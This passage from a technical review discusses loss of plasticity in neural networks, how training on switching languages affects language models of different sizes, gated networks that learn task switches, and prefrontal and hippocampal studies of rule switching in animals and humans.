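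One explanation treats the loss as a landscape and a good solution as the bottom of a basin. After a small change, the old solution still lies inside the basin of a good new one, and gradient descent can follow the minimum as it moves. An abrupt change replaces the landscape, so the weights may end up in a poor basin.

The proof assumes that each small step changes the loss from f(θ) to f(Wθ), where θ is the list of the network's weights and W is now a matrix close to the identity. The minimum then moves from θ* to W⁻¹θ*, a distance of at most ε‖θ*‖, where ε limits how far W differs from the identity. For example, if the basin has a radius of 1, the minimum lies 10 from the origin, and training has brought the weights within about 0.5 of the minimum, then the proof allows ε to be about 0.05. The minimum moves by less than 0.5, so the weights remain inside the new basin and the same argument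 applies to the next step.

The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. Networks with more weights than they need usually have flat directions, which violate the second assumption. More seriously, the proof assumes that an equally good solution always exists nearby, because f(Wθ) has the same lowest value as f(θ). This isn't true in the label experiment, where the lowest possible loss is 0 with ordinary labels but rises to ln 10, or about 2.3, halfway through the transition, when every target is uniform. The theorem fits gradual changes to the pixels better, because the first layer's weights can absorb a linear change in the input. But the loss of plasticity was mild even when the pixels changed abruptly, about 10% over 100 tasks.

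The argument also doesn't explain why the network withstood about 20 abrupt changes before it failed. Some effect must accumulate, because if landing in a new landscape were the whole problem, the first change should do as much harm as the fiftieth. Weight growth may contribute, since the permitted ε in the proof shrinks as ‖θ*‖ grows, making a network with larger weights less tolerant of a given relative change. Liu and Mou also found that smaller steps kept the loss less sharp and left fewer units dormant.

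The paper does not make clear whether the gradual and abrupt networks received the same amount of training. It reports 240 passes through the data per task for all methods and 50 intermediate steps per transition, but not whether the steps share those passes. With batches of 512 pictures, 240 passes are 2,400 updates. If the steps share them, each step gets about 48 updates, and the gradual network does well despite very little training on each version of the labels. If each step gets the full 240 passes, the gradual network makes about 120,000 updates per transition, which gives it far more time to learn, although it would also have avoided damage over far more updates.

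Patil and colleagues ran loss-smoothing experiments that gave each task the same number of updates with or without smoothing. Their results are consistent with Liu and Mou's. But smoothing throughout each task made the network worse, so making the change more gradual did not always help.

The uniform labels might themselves provide some of the protection. Training on them pulls the network's outputs towards zero, which could undo some of the growth from memorising the previous labels. Even a single intermediate stage with uniform labels reduced the decline. This effect can't explain the results on text, which had no uniform stage. A useful control for the digits would be to train on uniform labels for the same number of updates and then switch abruptly.

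Abrupt changes also don't always make a network lose its ability to learn. With a penalty on large weights, a bigger image network kept almost perfect training accuracy on both of Liu and Mou's larger image datasets. When the world itself changes abruptly, an artificial transition trains the network partly on targets that are no longer correct, so the network may preserve its ability to learn later regimes while recovering more slowly from the current change.

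### Language models and the effect of size

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied plasticity in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of one language before switching abruptly to the next, in the order English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The cycle then repeated with new samples.

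At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle. They scored the copy by the area under its loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text, which is in effect its average loss throughout this training. A lower score means faster or better learning. They then discarded the copy, so the original model never learned any Vietnamese.

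More training on other languages at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but later made learning it harder. The table shows when the score peaked, in tasks of 5 billion tokens each.

| Parameters (millions) | Task after which learning got worse |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 |
| 27 | 16 |
| 39 | 18 |
| 53 | 54 |
| 83 | 54 |
| 106 | 62 |
| 314 | 118 |

The onset came later in larger models, in line with earlier results on small image networks. The best-fitting power law was

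T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where T is the number of tasks before the onset and P the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size brings diminishing returns. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, however, so eight models are too few to rule out an exponent of 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to size.

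The effects were small. Before the onset, the score of the 53-million model improved by 0.5% and that of the 314-million model by just over 1.5%. The language immediately before the Vietnamese test mattered about as much. In the three smallest models, scores differed by about 2% between the most and least helpful preceding languages. To reduce this noise, the researchers located the onset using only tests after Chinese, German and Russian, and averaged each result with its neighbours. The estimated onset can still be off by many tasks because the curve is so flat near its lowest point.

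The onset also marks the point at which the model learned best, and long training became harmful overall only later. The 27-million-parameter model learned best after 16 tasks, or 80 billion tokens, but its score did not become worse than after the first cycle until 320 billion tokens. The score covers the whole period of learning, so it depends partly on how much the model's existing knowledge helps at the start. A higher (worse) score could therefore reflect less useful knowledge as well as a reduced ability to learn.

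Long training was enough to cause the decline, even without abrupt switches. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model became worse than it was at the start after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched. Switching apparently made the decline happen sooner.

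This is compatible with Liu and Mou's result. Random labels have no common structure, so each abrupt change forces the network to replace everything it has memorised, and their network failed completely. Languages have a lot in common, and the models' scores changed by around a percent. Abruptness can therefore greatly affect how severe the loss is, even if a network in a slowly changing or constant world also loses some plasticity eventually. Liu and Mou used at most 100 tasks, so their tests would not have detected a decline that took much longer to appear.

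The power law predicts an onset after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare these figures with a study by Springer and colleagues (2025), which found that a 1-billion model became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, while 7-billion models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies measured different things, and the 7-billion comparison shows only that the decline had not begun by 2 trillion tokens.

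The forecast for 7 billion parameters also extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest model in the study was 22 times smaller. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty in the fitted exponent alone allows an onset anywhere between about 3 and 26 trillion tokens. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the range is too wide to be useful. The power law also predicts only when learning starts to get worse, not how quickly or how far it declines, which would determine whether the decline matters in practice.

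## Recognising a regime that returns, in networks and in brains

Even a network that keeps its ability to learn wastes training if it relearns a regime every time that regime returns. If the mean in the running example alternates between 0 and 3 every 100 observations, each jump adds about 47 to the total squared error of an exponential average with a gain of 0.1. The thousandth jump adds as much as the first, because the average stores only one number and keeps no record of earlier regimes. Fixed share recovers within about two observations if one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 3, but someone has to supply those experts in advance. A network that learns from data has to build its own solution for each regime, protect it while other regimes are active, and use the errors after a switch to find it again.

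### A network that learns its own switches

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, show that gradient descent can do all of this in a small network. Its output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x + …,

where each W is a module, a complete table of weights from input to output, and each c is a gate, a single number that sets how much its module contributes. The main experiment has two modules and two tasks, the paper's term for regimes. Each task has its own random linear rule. The tasks alternate in blocks, and the network receives inputs and targets but no signal that a new block has begun.

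Training adjusts gates and weights together, under three constraints that imitate neurons. The gates learn faster than the weights, about 43 times as fast in the main experiment. One penalty discourages negative gates, and another, ½(|c₁| + |c₂| − 1)², keeps their total size near 1.

A case with two outputs and an input that always equals 1 shows how the gates protect old knowledge. Each module is then just a pair of numbers, w. Task A has the target (1, 0) and task B has the target (0, 1). If e is the target minus the output, gradient descent on half the squared error gives

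change in w = α·c·e and change in c = β·(w·e),

where α and β are the learning rates of the weights and gates.

Suppose module 1 has learned task A, module 2 has learned task B, gate 1 is at 1, and gate 2 is at 0. When task B begins, e = (−1, 1). Gate 1 falls because w₁·e = −1, and gate 2 rises because w₂·e = 1. Module 1 also starts to learn task B, but if the gates learn 40 times as fast as the modules, they finish switching before module 1 has changed much.

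If both modules have learned task A instead, no mixture of them can produce the target for task B. Learning task B then requires changing both modules, which overwrites task A. The table compares the two cases for α = 0.01 and β = 0.4, assuming the penalty holds the gates of the identical modules at ½.

| | Specialised modules | Identical modules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
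| Updates until squared error falls from 2 to 0.01 | 5 | about 510 |
| Module 1 afterwards | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.08, 0.92) |

Sandbrink and colleagues call the first kind of learning flexible and the second forgetful. For flexible learning, they derive how much a switch disturbs the modules. Let G be the difference between the gates, which goes from 1 to −1 during the switch, and let S measure how much more strongly each module represents its own task than the other module does. Starting from S = 1,

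S = √(1 − (α/2β)(1 − G²)).

Halfway through the switch, when G = 0, S drops to 0.71 if gates and weights learn equally fast, but only to 0.99 if the gates learn 40 times as fast. The formula leaves out changes that move both modules together towards the current task, and some of this learning also occurred in the paper's simulations.

### How the modules come to specialise

At the start of training, all the weights are close to zero and both gates are at ½. The gates hardly respond to errors because their updates are proportional to the weights. In the first few blocks, both modules therefore learn whichever task is active, and the error becomes small only towards the end of each block.

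Random differences between the modules then grow. If module 1 happens to fit task A slightly better, its gate rises during task A, and the limit on the total pushes the other gate down. A larger gate brings larger weight updates, so module 1 learns more of task A, which makes its gate respond faster. The limit favours specialisation only once the modules differ, since two identical modules with gates of ½ also satisfy it. If negative gates weren't penalised, almost any two modules could produce both targets without specialising.

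Longer blocks increase specialisation. To a first approximation, each block of task B undoes what the last block of task A did, but the feedback between gates and weights needs time to build up within a block, and its effect grows with the square of the block's length. Doubling the length quadruples the gain per pair of blocks and halves the number of pairs, so the same total training produces twice as much specialisation. This calculation applies only early in training and to blocks that are short compared with the gates' response time. In simulations with equal total training, Sandbrink and colleagues also found that specialisation depended on block length, gate speed and the strength of the penalties.

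As the modules specialised, the network adapted to each switch faster than to the one before. People who practise two alternating tasks also get faster at switching, and Sandbrink and colleagues found that the network's behaviour qualitatively matched data that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2019. Without the constraints, the network adapted more slowly with practice, possibly because long training had left it with weights that made further learning harder, as in the experiments on loss of plasticity.

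The stored modules also helped the network learn new combinations of tasks. After training on tasks A, B and C, it learned A + B, A + C and B + C much faster than the unconstrained network did. For each combination, it closed the gate of the module it didn't need and weighted the other two about equally.

An explicit gate for each module was unnecessary. In an ordinary two-layer linear network, Sandbrink and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the second layer and made that layer learn faster. The first layer split into groups of units for different tasks, and the second layer learned to select between them.

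### Where the gated network stops working

The number of modules has to suit the number of tasks. With fewer modules than tasks, the network cannot keep a separate solution for each. With four modules and two tasks, it spread each task over several modules unless the researchers also penalised large weights.

The theory assumes that tasks are orthogonal, meaning they require perpendicular outputs for the same input. As Sandbrink and colleagues made two tasks more alike, specialisation declined gradually. But when three overlapping tasks were each the sum of two of three underlying rules, the modules learned the underlying rules.

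The only nonlinear tests were small. In one, a network that already recognised handwritten digits switched between the usual labels and labels reordered to put even digits before odd ones. The network with gates soon learned to recover its accuracy quickly after each switch, while the version without the constraints had to keep relearning. The pretrained features were useful in both tasks, so only the network's last step needed to switch. Sandbrink and colleagues leave recurrent networks and transformers to future work. Their experiments also used only two or three main tasks, which returned after short gaps, so they do not show how long a module survives when its task is absent.

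### Choosing a memory by surprise

*Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (Barry and Gerstner, 2024) describes another way to select among stored solutions. Its simulated neurons communicate by brief pulses, as real ones do. The network receives a sequence of images, and a rule determines which images can follow each one. For example, "pen" or "hat" might follow "apple" under one rule, and "car" might follow it under another. The rule changes without notice.

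One group of simulated neurons responds when an expected image fails to appear, and another responds when an unexpected one does. Their combined activity is the surprise signal, which speeds up changes in the network's connections. After a switch, the network adds a new transition to its expectations after observing it once. Its accuracy was only slightly below that of Bayesian online change-point detection.

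This fast learning overwrites the old rule if the network has only one set of connections. Barry and Gerstner therefore gave the network several modules, each of which predicts every image. Only the module with the smallest prediction error learns. When the current module's error is small, it refines its memory. When the error is large, the network switches to another module, which leaves the old memory intact.

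In a simulation with five modules and four rules, a returning rule reactivated the module that had learned it. The fifth module stayed unused and available for another rule. A returning rule caused a smaller surprise signal than a new rule did, because the error fell as soon as the old module took over. Like the gated network, this one needs at least as many modules as there are rules.

Barry and Gerstner also asked 85 people to watch similar sequences and report their surprise with a slider. Among participants who experienced a rule change, the reports correlated at 0.76 with the simulated signal. The correlation is weak support for the particular mechanism, since any model in which surprise declines with experience and jumps at the change would fit fairly well.

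### Abrupt changes in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals change their behaviour when rules change. In rats, researchers can record several of its neurons at once through fine wires and treat their firing rates much like the activations in a layer of an artificial neural network.

In *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions* (2010), Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues trained rats to follow a visual cue to get food, then changed the rule without warning. The rats had to try alternatives until they found the new rule. At about the time they adopted it, the pattern of prefrontal activity changed abruptly rather than gradually.

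Neural activity can also change abruptly before an animal has found a new solution. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* (Caracheo, Emberly and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments by Karlsson and colleagues (2012) in which many prefrontal neurons changed their activity together when rats gave up an old belief and began to explore. This change resembles a signal to discard old data more than the selection of a stored rule.

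Caracheo and colleagues' own experiment gives reason for caution about both interpretations. They let rats explore a box for 15 minutes and then dropped a food pellet into it every 10 seconds. Many neurons sharply increased or decreased their firing when the food began to fall, even though the rats had no new rule to work out, so abrupt transitions do not necessarily reflect rule learning. The researchers identified these transitions with a hidden Markov model, whose separate states can make change look more discrete than it is, but the sharp jumps were also visible in single neurons.

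*Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations* (2025) reports that, after a rule switch, the prefrontal representation of the rule changed at about the same time as dopamine neurons began to predict rewards correctly. Timing alone cannot show what triggers a transition, because either change could have caused the other, or a third change could have caused both.

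### Learning faster by changing state

A sudden change in activity could itself speed up learning. Nassar and colleagues suggest that the brain may respond to a regime change by switching to a new internal state and attaching new information to it, rather than by raising a general learning rate.

A simple network can work this way. A small group of active units represents its current state, and the network stores each observation in the connections from that group to a set of output units. Each output unit stands for one value, and the prediction is the average of these values, weighted by how much input each unit receives. While the same group stays active, new observations mix with old ones. A surprising observation activates a different group, whose connections don't store anything yet.

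In the running example, suppose the network predicts 0 and then observes 3. If the group stays the same and the new observation gets a tenth of the total weight, the next prediction is 0.3. If an entirely new group replaces it, that group has recorded only this observation, so the next prediction is 3. The effective learning rate, or gain, is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the rule for changing connections is the same. If only some of the units change, the effective rate lies in between.

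The same mechanism can leave predictions almost unaffected by an outlier. The surprising observation again activates a new group, which stores it, but the old group takes over again before the next prediction. Surprise therefore triggers a change of state in both cases, and learning depends on whether the new state lasts. This would explain why the P300 grew after both kinds of surprise in the cannon experiment by Nassar and colleagues, while people learned more from one kind and less from the other. But the network needs advance information about which kind to expect, and enough states that a new one is always available.

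*Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (2024) confirms that people adjust their learning rate from one observation to the next in response to single change points. Behaviour alone cannot show whether they do this by changing state, because a variable learning rate would produce the same predictions.

### When the same rule comes back

If the prefrontal cortex stores each rule as its own pattern of activity, that pattern should reappear when the rule returns. Malagon-Vina, Ciocchi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Fluid network dynamics in the prefrontal cortex during multiple strategy switching*. Rats started from the north or south arm of a cross-shaped maze and chose between the east and west arms. One of four rules determined where the food was: go east, go west, turn left or turn right. Once a rat had made 13 correct choices in 15 trials,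 the rule changed without warning. In some sessions, an earlier rule came back.

The researchers recorded 300 neurons from three rats. Within a session, trials under the same rule had similar activity patterns, which formed a cluster. When a rule returned, however, activity formed a new cluster. Two kinds of classifier trained to recognise a rule's first presentation identified other trials from that presentation but failed when the rule was repeated. Activity differed between the two presentations about as much as it did between two different rules separated by the same number of switches.

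Slow drift might have produced the same result, since a repetition always comes later. Malagon-Vina and colleagues found that the distance between clusters depended on the number of rules in between (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸) but not detectably on the number of trials (p = 0.78). The result also held after they removed the part of each neuron's activity that the rat's path and speed could explain.

This is what one would expect if every change moved the network into a fresh state, and it is the opposite of what Barry and Gerstner's modules do. The rats may still have stored the old rule, for instance in another brain area or in connections that the firing rates did not reveal. The prefrontal cortex could also contain a stable signal for the rule. Because the comparisons used the whole pattern of activity, other activity that changed with every switch could have hidden that signal. The sessions that the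 paper illustrates included only 12 to 24 neurons, so a stable signal in other neurons would have been easy to miss.

In mice that switched repeatedly between two rules, cortical activity differed depending on the rule. Chang, Finkel and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas*, trained mice to lick after a touch and ignore a light, or the reverse. The rules alternated in blocks of about 60 trials, and for the first eight trials of each block, only the rewards indicated which rule applied. A classifier using activity from the tenth of a second before each stimulus identified the rule with a median accuracy of 70% in one motor area and 68% in another, compared with 52% and 55% for shuffled data. In two sensory areas, accuracy was only slightly above 60%.

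These results don't directly contradict those from the rats. A rule can leave a recognisable trace even if the overall activity never returns to the same state, and a classifier fitted to trials from several blocks can learn to combine different states. The tasks and brain areas also differed.

Chang and colleagues used light to suppress the motor areas before the stimulus, and the mice then detected touches less well under the rules. This shows that activity before the stimulus affects performance rather than only correlating with it. But the suppression could have disrupted preparation for movement as well as the rule signal, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rule signal.

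### A context code in the human hippocampus

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients for *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. The patients did a reversal task with images, which Zeng and Wang later adapted for language models using nonsense words.

The researchers recorded from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and from the amygdala, the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex. In the hippocampus alone, they found an abstract representation of several task variables at once, with the kind of parallel geometry that Zeng and Wang looked for in language models. This structure appeared only after patients had learned to infer the whole reversal from a single image. It was similar whether they had learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions.

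The instructions show that the abstract structure does not require long experience with reversals, and that someone who understands an explanation can apparently build it quickly. But the study is correlational. Patients who succeed at inference may also be more attentive or more certain of the context, and either could make the context easier to decode from their neurons.

The prefrontal cortex may also hold such a code. Benna and colleagues (2019) had earlier reported abstract representations in two prefrontal areas, as well as the hippocampus, of monkeys performing repeated reversals (meeting abstract, *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*). They found similar representations in a simulated network trained with backpropagation.

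A context code also has to become active at the right time. In a doctoral dissertation, Courellis (2025) reports that the state of context-representing neurons in the medial frontal cortex just after an instruction predicts how much performance drops after a change of task (the "switching cost"). The gated network is in a similar state during a switch, when the right module exists but its gate has not fully opened.

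### The case for copying the brain

In *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) argue that AI should borrow from these mechanisms because animals often learn a changed rule within a few trials, while gradient descent usually needs many repetitions. Models that adapt from context are fast, but the paper argues that they remain limited by their training data and need a lot of computation to process long contexts.

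They recommend two kinds of mechanism. The first concerns the dynamics of neural activity. A recurrent network can have attractors, stable patterns towards which its activity returns after a disturbance. Gradual evidence can make an attractor disappear, and activity then moves to another one. An equation with a single activity level x shows how:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

When h = 0, activity is stable at −1 and 1. Suppose activity starts at −1, which represents the old rule, and each piece of contrary evidence raises h by 0.05. After seven pieces, h is 0.35 and the stable level has only moved to −0.71. The eighth raises h to 0.40, above the critical value of 0.385, so the old stable level disappears and activity moves to 1.16. The response is abrupt even though the evidence grew steadily, and one outlier would not have triggered it. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe suggest that such transitions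 could explain the jumps in prefrontal activity.

Their other recommendation is to let connections change at several speeds. In the hippocampus, some connections can change within seconds and store an event after one or a few exposures. The brain can later replay the event during sleep and integrate it into slower memory in the cortex. AI systems already use replay, but they rarely combine fast and slow learning in this way. The gated network supports this recommendation, since its fast gates protect its slow weights.

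When a response no longer brings a reward, an animal stops making it, but quickly resumes once the reward returns. The animal has suppressed the response instead of erasing it. Similarly, the networks trained by Luo and colleagues stopped following deleted grammar rules in their output long before their representations of those rules faded.

Comparing the learning speeds of animals and networks is less fair than it looks, because the animals in these experiments have had a lot of relevant training. Malagon-Vina and colleagues' rats first explored the maze, then made 30 to 50 runs in which either arm gave food, and then practised the full task in daily sessions with several rule changes. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe acknowledge this kind of preparation, which trainers call shaping. The rats had learned which actions could matter and that rules change, so a network starting from random weights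 is the wrong comparison. The transformers that Dudley and colleagues trained on sequences with changes also recovered within a few observations.

Learning by gradient descent can also be fast and abrupt. Sandbrink and colleagues' network uses only gradient descent, and it switches quickly once the modules exist. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe themselves note that networks trained by gradient descent can change suddenly, and that researchers have linked some of these jumps to attractors appearing or disappearing. Abrupt change is therefore not a sign of a uniquely biological mechanism, and making a predictor change abruptly would not by itself make it adapt better.

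The recordings are consistent with many mechanisms. Caracheo and colleagues recorded an average of 20 neurons at a time, too few to tell whether an abrupt transition came from a vanishing attractor, a selected module or a new input from elsewhere in the brain. Most of the studies also observed neural activity without changing it. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe propose training AI models to reproduce recorded neural activity and behaviour together, so that the models acquire the brain's dynamics. But a model can match 20 recorded neurons in many ways, so researchers would also need to test whether it correctly predicts what happens when they disturb those neurons or bring back a rule the animal has not used for weeks.
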